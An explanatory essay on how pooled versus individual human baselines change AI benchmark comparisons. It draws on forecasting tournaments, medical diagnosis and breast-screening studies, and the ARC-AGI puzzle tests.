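The spring results fit this explanation. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25, so pooling improved the bots' score by more than three points. A proper test would need the forecasts that the professionals made before they saw anyone else's. If those were as scattered as the bots' forecasts, discussion would account for much of the individual professionals' advantage.

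The individual ranking is also much less certain than "nine of ten" suggests. It uses peer scores, which measure how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants on the same question. In spring, the best professional averaged 25.3 (95% interval 18.9 to 31.7) and the ninth averaged 20.6 (13.6 to 27.6). With intervals that wide on about 100 questions, most of the order within the top ten could be luck.

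The ranking adds up each forecaster's points instead of averaging them, so a good forecaster loses ground by missing questions. GreeneiBot2, the highest-ranked bot, averaged 20.49 over 94 questions, and the ninth-ranked professional averaged 20.57 over 98. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 questions but averaged 23.16, higher than six of the ten professionals. **Nine professionals beat every bot in spring on total points, but at most four did on average score.** Using the total makes sense because an entrant can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. But missing a question is weak evidence of how well a bot forecasts, and some bots miss questions because of a software failure.

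The nine professionals who finished ahead of every bot are not nine independent pieces of evidence, because they discussed the questions and a good group forecast could raise several of their scores at once. The drop from nine to four in summer could likewise come from a few questions on which the group was wrong. The number of bots also rose from 173 to 274, which gave more of them a chance to reach the top of the ranking by luck. Wilson notes that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck will misrank one of them, and considers the team comparison more rigorous.

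### How many bots to pool

Metaculus also tested how the size of the bot team affected the spring result. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. The team of four did best, but the differences between these small teams were within the noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50. A team of all 173 did clearly worse than a team of ten.

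In summer the same choice changed the score by almost 12 points. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, slightly worse than the bot team of Q3 2024. A reader who saw only the larger team's score might think that AI forecasting had made no progress in two years.

The larger team did worse because most of its members were weaker, and a median weights them the same as the best ones. Pooling all 274 bots would be reasonable for measuring what bot makers can do as a group, but the professionals were selected, so a selected bot team is the closer match.

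The human team's size of ten is also somewhat arbitrary. The spring analysis varied only the number of bots, so it doesn't show whether five professionals, or one working alone, would have done as well as all ten. Knowing this would help show how much of the human score depends on having a panel.

### Beating the crowd

Many claims about AI forecasting use the Metaculus community prediction as the human baseline. This is the median forecast of everyone who answers a question on the site, with more weight on recent forecasts. It is easier to beat than the professional panel but harder to beat than almost any individual. It would have ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

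In May 2026, Metaculus's simple bots were still slightly below the crowd and far below the professionals. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from July 2026, adjusts their results to account for the more elaborate bots that developers build. Using Metaculus's estimate that good software around a model is worth about nine months of model progress, the essay puts the best AI forecasters at about 31 on a scale where the professionals score 36 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores zero. It expects AI to match the professionals in about six months.

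That five-point gap is close to the gap between the top bot and the professional team in spring (4.5 points), although the scales are only roughly comparable. An evaluator could report that AI was about six months behind or already level, depending on whether they counted one bot or ten as "AI".

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* was an early paper that claimed AI models had matched the human crowd. It pooled forecasts from 12 models, from GPT-4 down to systems small enough to run on a good home computer. The researchers asked each model for three forecasts on each of 31 yes-or-no questions, within 48 hours of the question opening. They compared the models' median with the human median from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, in which 925 people made at least one forecast.

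The models' Brier score of 0.20 was close to the people's 0.19, but there were too few questions to rule out a real gap. The paper's title says that the models "rival human crowd accuracy".

The researchers went further in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and found the two crowds equivalent. A company that builds AI forecasters published a critique of the definition of "equivalent", which allowed Brier scores to differ by up to 0.081. That margin is very generous, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the human crowd. The company had a commercial interest, and said openly that much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast so well, but its objection holds because anyone can check the arithmetic.

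They also pointed out that nine of the 12 models had no internet access, so the median would usually miss recent news. The models shared a bias that pooling couldn't remove. Their forecasts averaged well above 50%, although about half of the events didn't happen.

In the study's second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. The models' forecasts contained useful information of their own, but the models didn't combine it well with the human median.

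Readers of the critique disagreed about whether the crowd was a fair standard. The critique defined a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently outperforms the crowd on a large random set of questions. One reader objected that the crowd already performs at a superhuman level. Another replied that this was partly because the crowd forecast gives more weight to recent predictions, so an AI system might beat most individuals just by keeping up with the news. Evaluators could check this by comparing the AI only with forecasts that people made on the same day.

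Lu (2025) found that language models outperformed the crowd but not expert forecasters, so whether AI appears to have overtaken people depends on the choice of baseline. The experts' lead is consistent with Metaculus's own results from the first half of 2025, when professional forecasters easily beat the bots.

### The Metaculus Cups

Anyone, human or bot, can enter the Metaculus Cup, and entrants compete as individuals. Each season has about 50 questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections.

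People took first and second place in the Spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the AI forecasting company Preseen, came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat, because luck plays a large part in any forecasting competition. The next season provided some evidence of luck's role. Midway through the Summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

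At that stage, forecasters on Metaculus thought there was a 15% chance that a bot would win the Summer Cup. By 20 August a bot was in the lead, though the contest was still running:

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

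Bots held five of the top ten places. But De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

The Cups do reward persistence, which is easy for a bot. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. A person with a job might skip such questions or make a quick guess. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

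The large number of casual entrants can also inflate a bot's rank. In the Spring Cup, a simple Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group. Most of the entrants it beat overall had answered too few questions to have much chance of a high total.

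In the Fall 2026 Cup, Metaculus has also matched its community prediction against one expert, the guest forecaster Kiko Llaneras. If the crowd wins, Metaculus will add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool. The Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

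## Medical diagnosis: one doctor, two readers or a pooled group

A patient may see only one doctor, but difficult cases often go to a specialist or a hospital team, and in many countries two people read every breast-screening scan. Studies that compare AI with doctors usually score each doctor working alone, often without reference tools. In these studies, AI now beats the average doctor on most written cases. There is much less evidence on how AI compares with doctors' pooled answers, and those results are more even.

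### Doctors working alone on written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes teaching cases about real patients with rare or puzzling illnesses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, turns 304 of these cases into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers the questions, and another model grades the diagnosis.

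The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They had no colleagues to consult and couldn't use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. On average they spent about 12 minutes on a case.

| | Right diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 19.9% | $2,963 |
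| Best doctor | 41% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels pooled | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as ranking the likely diseases, arguing against the leading diagnosis and objecting to expensive tests. The headline result, that AI was four times as accurate as doctors, therefore compares a simulated panel with doctors working alone. But this mismatch explains little of the gap, because the language model o3 scored almost as well without the panel.

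The choice of doctors and the ban on outside help probably matter more. Nori and colleagues had good reason for the ban, since the published solutions are online. But a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist, which the exercise didn't allow. Nori and colleagues ask whether evaluators should compare AI with individual doctors or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists".

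The study's data could help answer this. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, about 14 per case, which is enough to calculate a pooled score. On a typical case most doctors were wrong, but their wrong answers may have varied enough that the right one was still the most common. A pool could therefore have scored well above 20%, though probably not close to 80% on cases this obscure.

Another study of the same case series used a much stronger human baseline. In each published case, an expert explains how they would reach a diagnosis. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) compared these experts with CaBot, an AI system that searches the medical literature and writes in the experts' style. They describe CaBot's final diagnoses as about as accurate as the experts'. CaBot used o3 in this comparison, the model that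 was four times as accurate as the generalists in Microsoft's study. The two tests differed in that CaBot and the experts saw the full case presentation at the start, but the quality of the human baseline probably explains much of the difference in results.

Buckley and colleagues also asked five internal medicine doctors to rate CaBot's discussions and the experts' without knowing which was which. Over 22 cases, the doctors rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. These ratings are weaker evidence than accuracy, because a discussion can be convincing but wrong, and three of the five raters were still in training.

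### Two doctors in an emergency room

The best-known comparison on real patients first appeared in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. *Science* published it in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title, as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The published version reports on 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses for every patient, using only text from the medical record. Two other doctors, who didn't know who or what had written each list, judged whether it contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

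| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor. By admission, when the record contained much more information, its lead had shrunk to two patients.

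Brodeur and colleagues scored the two doctors separately, but their results allow a rough estimate of how the doctors might have done together. A list counts as right if it contains the diagnosis, so a merged list would be right whenever either doctor's was. The first doctor missed the diagnosis for 34 patients at triage. If the second had caught nine of those, the merged lists would have tied with o1. The second doctor was right for about half of all patients, so catching about a quarter of the first doctor's misses seems quite achievable. If their errors were independent, the merged lists would have scored about 78%, compared with o1's 67%.

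Merged lists would also be longer, which would make them less useful to a doctor who has to decide what to do next. A fair test would limit o1 and the pair to the same number of diagnoses. But the triage result is compatible with o1 beating each doctor individually and losing to the pair.

The paper describes a baseline of "hundreds of physicians", but only two took part in the emergency-room comparison. Most of the others come from earlier studies whose written cases the researchers reused. On six diagnostic cases, the model (an early version of o1) had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary references. The estimated difference was about 20 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so it wasn't statistically significant. The model and the doctors also didn't differ significantly in how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses (those too dangerous to overlook) they listed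 at triage. So the abstract's statement that the model outperformed doctors "in all experiments" is too strong if it means a clear lead on every measure.

The largest gap was on five cases about managing a patient's treatment. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references. A letter from allenlimd, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this 55-point gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. Scoring sheets that award points for each suitable step can favour longer answers, and a busy doctor may leave out steps that seem obvious.

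News coverage broadened the claim. The doctors and o1 gave second opinions from written records and did not treat anyone. The headline of Angelo (2026), *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, continues with "in the ER", although an emergency doctor also examines patients and decides what to do first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro made a similar objection to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions".

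### A company's test with newer models

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system called Doctorina on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Eight doctors, three of them still in training, each took about 30 cases in a single session of roughly six hours. They questioned a simulated patient by text and had no reference tools.

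| | Agreed with the designated diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% |
| Average doctor | 57.0% |

The study had no external grant. Six of its nine authors have ties to Doctorina, and one of them co-founded it. Several design choices could have helped Doctorina. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a doctor. The company's development lead decided which two of Doctorina's four runs were eligible, and the main analysis used the one with fewer technical failures. The simulated patient ran on o3, the same model that Doctorina used to question it. The researchers also chose the final main outcome after the study had begun, because their records didn't let them use one of the measures they had planned.

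These problems are a good reason to doubt Doctorina's small lead over Kimi K3, which wasn't statistically significant anyway. They are less likely to explain the whole 25-point lead over the doctors. Doctorina's other eligible run led them by 23.7 points, and four general-purpose models from other companies also beat the doctors' average. Even the doctor who came closest was 6.7 points behind Doctorina on the same cases.

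A doctor with ordinary reference tools might have done better, but the lack of these tools is unlikely to be the only reason doctors lose these comparisons. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who could use traditional resources averaged 75%, while the AI alone scored 90%.

For 90 of the Polish cases, two doctors had answered independently. Nkansah and colleagues averaged the two doctors' scores, so if one was right and the other wrong, the human side got half a point. This is a sound way to measure a typical doctor, but it leaves out the benefit of a second opinion.

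### What pooling does for doctors

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) was the largest early study of that benefit. It used the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students solve written teaching cases, and combined the answers that people working separately had given to 1,572 cases. About a fifth of the users were students, and most of the rest were doctors still in training.

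Each person gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and the group's list ranked diagnoses by total points. Suppose three doctors see a patient with chest pain:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Blood clot in the lung | Pneumonia |
| Doctor B | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
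| Doctor C | Heart attack | Blood clot in the lung |

The blood clot gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1.5 and the heart attack gets 1. The group puts the blood clot first, although only one of its members did. A vote on first choices alone would have ended in a three-way tie.

An answer was right if the diagnosis appeared in the top three:

| | Right diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
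| One person | 62.5% |
| Group of two | about 75% |
| Group of five | about 80% |
| Group of nine | 85.6% |

Going from one person to two produced more than half of the improvement gained by going from one to nine. Individual specialists scored 66.3% on cases in their own field, below the 77.7% scored by groups of two non-specialists and the 85.5% scored by groups of nine.

Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the doctors' knowledge rather than from allowing more guesses. The scoring might explain part of it, because a person who named only one disease had one chance to be right, while a group could fill all three places. But when Barnett and colleagues counted only the first choice of each person and group, groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

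The pooling rule also changed the result. When only the group's first diagnosis counted, nine people scored 70.3% with ranked points and 62.3% with equal weight for every diagnosis on a person's list. Equal weights would have lowered the human baseline by eight points, with the same people and answers.

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of general practitioners by combining their separate answers, and found that pooling also helps in everyday practice cases (*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*).

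### AI against the pool

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added language models to the comparison in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 cases from the same website, about 40,000 answers from doctors, and five models from around 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Four of the five models beat the average doctor. All five models pooled together did better than 85% of the individual doctors on the cases each doctor had solved.

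The paper also reports how often each side failed to list the right diagnosis at all, which allows a comparison with pooled doctors:

| | Right diagnosis somewhere in the top five |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 51% |
| Weakest model | 46% |
| Best model | 66% |
| Five doctors, pooled | 78% |

The best model beat a single doctor by 15 points and lost to five doctors by 12. The 15-point gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers asked every model for five diagnoses while a doctor could stop after one. But the reversal is clear, and it comes entirely from comparing the model with five doctors instead of one.

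Groups that mixed doctors and models did best. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five doctors in 55% to 65%. The models were more likely to agree with each other than with the doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so adding a doctor to a group of models brought in more new information than adding another model would have. Replacing one doctor in a group with one of the two best models also made the group more accurate.

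An earlier test on the same website supports the same conclusion. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) gave four models 200 cases drawn at random from those Barnett and colleagues had used. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in its top five 72% of the time, and the four models pooled did so 78% of the time. Groups of nine people had scored 89.6% by a top-five measure on the full set. The comparison isn't exact, because the 200 cases were a text-only sample, but sampling error can't easily explain the 12-point gap between the pooled models and the groups.

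These models are now several generations old. No published study seems to compare one of the leading models of late 2026 with a pool of doctors on the same difficult written cases. The closest recent comparison is *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, from May 2026, which covers a simpler task, identifying the diagnosis from the text of a radiology report on bones, joints or muscles. The model got 95.7% right, compared with 86.5% for single readers. It did no better than the readers' consensus. They differed on only two of 23 cases, and each was right on one.

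A tie on 23 cases doesn't rule out a large difference in either direction, but it does show that a nine-point lead over individuals can disappear when their answers are pooled.

Barnett's older results give a rough idea of how much pooling might raise the scores in the newer studies. If the Polish doctors had gained the 19.7 points that Barnett's groups of nine did, their score would have risen from 57% to about 77%. That would put them ahead of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, just behind Kimi K3 and five points behind Doctorina. On Microsoft's cases, the same gain would take the generalists from 20% to about 40%, still far behind the AI. Pooling might therefore be enough to bring doctors' scores close to those of AI systems on ordinary cases, but it can't supply knowledge of a rare disease if nobody in the group knows about it.

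### Two readers with arbitration

Pooling is already routine in breast screening in many countries. Two people each read the mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration.

A hypothetical example shows why programmes pay for this. Suppose each reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 6% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. When the readers disagree, the arbitrator recalls 75% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without it.

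| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 80% | 6% |
| Recall if either reader flags the scan | 96% | 11.6% |
| Recall only if both readers flag it | 64% | 0.4% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 88% | 1.5% |

Two readers with arbitration find more cancers than one reader and cause far fewer false alarms. Without arbitration, a programme could find more cancers only by causing more false alarms, or reduce false alarms only by missing more cancers. Real readers gain less because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

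Suppose an AI system finds 84% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women. On both measures, it is better than a single reader but worse than double reading with arbitration. A study that used one radiologist as the human baseline would find the AI clearly better, but a programme that then replaced both readers with the system would miss more cancers and recall more healthy women.

The evidence in 2021 was even less favourable to AI than this example. The *BMJ* review *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman et al., 2021) found that almost all the systems in the large studies were less accurate than one radiologist, and none was as accurate as two or more radiologists deciding together. Some small studies had found AI more accurate than single radiologists, but the radiologists in those studies read specially assembled sets of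 scans in a laboratory. Radiologists may read differently when cancers are much more common than usual and no patient depends on the answer.

Later studies have mostly tested AI as part of the screening process instead of as a replacement for it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Most of the scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could also see the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

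Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, report that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that the trial had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

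*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar increase in detection when it compared double reading with and without AI support for about 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they didn't recall more women. This evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial because the radiologists chose when to use the software.

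The Swedish trial shows that a process with AI and fewer human readings can at least match full double reading. For a screening programme short of radiologists, this is more useful than a finding that AI alone is as accurate as two radiologists. Neither study shows the latter, since radiologists still made the decisions in both.

### Skin lesions: individual dermatologists and a room of 120

Skin-cancer studies have used both individual and pooled baselines. In *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms for pigmented skin lesion classification*, Tschandl and colleagues (2019) had 511 people sort images of skin lesions into seven types, in batches of 30. Experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 correct out of 30, while the three best algorithms averaged 25.4.

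Winkler and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Collective human intelligence outperforms artificial intelligence in a skin lesion classification task*. They showed 30 cases to 120 dermatologists, who voted on whether each lesion was benign or malignant. The majority vote was right in 24 cases and the AI system in 21.

The dermatologists in Winkler's study averaged about 76% individually, which was already better than the AI system's 70%, so pooling did not reverse the result. It raised the human score by only about four points, and the rest of the difference between the two studies must come from the systems, the images or the people. Tschandl's comparison used the three best of 139 algorithms, while Winkler's team tested systems they had chosen beforehand.

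Pooling 120 dermatologists produced only a small gain. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 120 people who were each right 76% of the time would almost never have been wrong. The vote still missed six of the 30 lesions, probably because the appearance of those six misled most of the dermatologists. As with the A/B-test experts discussed earlier, the vote contained far fewer independent opinions than people.

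### The standard of care as a baseline

The natural human baseline for deciding whether to use an AI system is what patients would get without it. That is the accuracy of the whole procedure in a programme with two readers and arbitration, and the accuracy of one reader in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The invented AI system above would improve screening in the United States but harm it in the two-reader programme.

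This baseline doesn't need to be the strongest that people could achieve. A pool of nine specialists might beat an AI system on nearly every case, but its score is irrelevant to a routine patient if no hospital would assemble such a pool for them. Beating a generalist who can't look anything up is also a poor argument for using AI in a hospital where the generalist can call a specialist. Nori and colleagues say their system might help most in remote and under-resourced clinics, where a lone generalist is a fairly realistic comparison.

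If a doctor will make the final decision, the evaluation should compare doctors with and without the AI system. Using an AI that is more accurate than doctors doesn't always make them as accurate as the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who worked with the AI scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who worked with it wasn't statistically significant. In Brodeur's treatment cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%).

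The surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison told the Science Media Centre that a good list of possible diagnoses doesn't necessarily mean better care. Trials still need to show whether such tools reduce harm and unnecessary tests. Microsoft's cases can't show whether they reduce unnecessary tests, because every patient in them was ill. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases but perform very badly in a family practice.

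The standard of care is a less suitable baseline for claims about what AI can do in general. It varies between countries and can be poor, so an AI that beats it might only be better than bad practice. It also changes, so if software made it cheap for a clinic to collect four more opinions on a difficult case, the pooled group in Zöller's study would become a realistic alternative to AI.

### When experts also write the answer key

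A human baseline in medicine may share its errors with the answer key, because doctors often provide both. The effect is strongest when the doctors being tested are also the panel whose majority vote defines the right answer. Suppose three doctors, each right 80% of the time, independently decide whether a scan shows a disease. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. Evaluators then score everyone against that majority:

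| | True accuracy | Score against the doctors' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three doctors | 80% | 84% |
| AI system as good as a doctor | 80% | 74% |
| AI system with half as many errors | 90% | 82% |

An AI system with half a doctor's error rate appears slightly worse than a doctor. The doctors' scores are too high because each doctor helped write the key and needs only one of the other two to agree in order to match it. If three different doctors wrote the key, each tested doctor would score 74%, the same as an equally accurate AI system. That would make the comparison fair, but a key that is wrong 10% of the time would still understate the better system's advantage.

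An answer key based on later events avoids much of this. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* reports that on the Human Diagnosis Project, the doctor who submits a case knows the diagnosis from follow-up, and a panel of experts then reviews the case. The people who solve the case do not help set the answer. In Nkansah's study, the patients were invented, so there was no later event to check. Three clinicians had to approve each designated diagnosis, so the paper reports "concordance" with it instead of accuracy.

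Biopsy results can also be missing for cancers that the readers overlooked, because in screening doctors usually take a biopsy only after a reader has flagged the scan. If AI spots a tumour that both readers missed, a study of old scans will count this as a false alarm unless the cancer comes to light during follow-up. Short follow-up therefore favours the human readers. A trial like MASAI has another advantage here, because the AI's findings could lead to a recall and the researchers then counted the cancers that appeared later in both groups.

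## ARC-AGI: puzzles that some people can solve

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI, often uses a human baseline that counts a puzzle as solved if one or two people out of about ten solved it. By that standard, humans solve 100% of the puzzles in the two latest versions, although the average participant seems to have solved only about half. This baseline is more generous than one based on doctors' pooled diagnoses, because the doctors have to settle on a final list, which can be wrong.

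### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, if the rule is that objects fall, coloured blocks float in the first grid and rest on the bottom edge in the second. The test-taker then gets a grid with blocks in new places and has to draw where they land. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

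ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual competition.

### ARC-AGI-1: the average participant and the 98% "panel"

ARC Prize's leaderboard gave a "Human Panel" score of 98% for the first version. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this was one person's score. Two people tried all 100 private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every puzzle. Nothing more is known about them, but they were probably not typical.

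LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested a much broader group. They gave 1,729 online workers a random handful of the public puzzles, usually five, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each puzzle. These are the results for the harder of the two public sets:

| | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
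| Solved by at least one participant | 95.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

A score this high, which counts a puzzle as solved if anyone solves it, is very weak evidence of how well the average person does. If all the puzzles were equally hard, ten people who each had only a 36% chance of solving any given one would also solve 98.8% between them.

The average is also uncertain because about a quarter of the people who started the harder set left before finishing. Assuming they would have failed all their remaining puzzles lowers the average after three attempts to 56%, while assuming they would have solved them all raises it to 69%. LeGris and colleagues also warn that the average comes from online workers paid at a particular rate, and that different incentives might change it.

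AI passed the average participant long before it reached the 98% figure. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of puzzles at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). One of the o3 versions OpenAI later released scored 53%, below the average participant. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of recent model scores, shows Claude Fable 5 scoring 98.5% in June 2026. AI therefore reached "human level" on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 or up to 18 months later, depending on whether the baseline is the average participant or the 98% figure.

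### ARC-AGI-2: at least two solvers

For the second version, ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from varied occupations, who worked alone in a conference room for 90 minutes at a time. They earned $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidate puzzles required more than one answer grid, and for those, one correct grid was enough.

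The human score of 100% follows from this rule, because ARC Prize removed the puzzles that too few people solved. If it had kept only puzzles that at least two of ten AI models could solve, AI would have scored 100%. Pooling had a similar effect on AI entries in the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020. The best entry solved 20% of the puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues note that 49% were solved by at least one entry.

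The rule is also much easier to satisfy when more people try a puzzle, and the number who tried each one ranged from two to ten. Assuming that people succeed or fail independently, the chance that a puzzle passes is:

| Share of people who can solve it | Two people try it | Ten people try it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 30% | 9% | 85% |
| 50% | 25% | 99% |

With ten testers, a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has about a one-in-four chance of getting into the test. There were probably many such candidates, since by the forum post's estimate more than 300 puzzles had fewer than two solvers.

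The average participant's score depends on which puzzles are included and how the average is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report that people got 62% of all attempted answer grids right, including those for puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. For the final benchmark, they report 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when every puzzle does. But the final benchmark includes a large set of easier training puzzles. The forum post's estimate covers only the 120 "semi-private" puzzles on which ARC Prize scores AI models. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of these, out of the nine or ten who typically tried, which gives an average human score of 48% to 53%. This is a rough estimate because the 4.8 was read from a chart.

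That estimate may well understate what people can do. Any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a quick look counted as failing it. People also earned $5 per solution in a limited time, so they could make more money by abandoning the hard puzzles.

If the average participant scored about 53%, AI matched that average in December 2025. ARC Prize reported that month that Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54%, according to IntuitionLabs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every version of the human average.

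The highest model score on ARC Prize's list is 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which is about five puzzles short of the 100% figure. The forum post suggested that some puzzles might have several reasonable answers, and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. Since GPT-6.2 has done so, there are probably few puzzles where finding the official answer is mostly luck.

Even small systems now do far better than the average participant. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.2% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard, using an open model and four modest graphics processors with no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

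### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what the goal is. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

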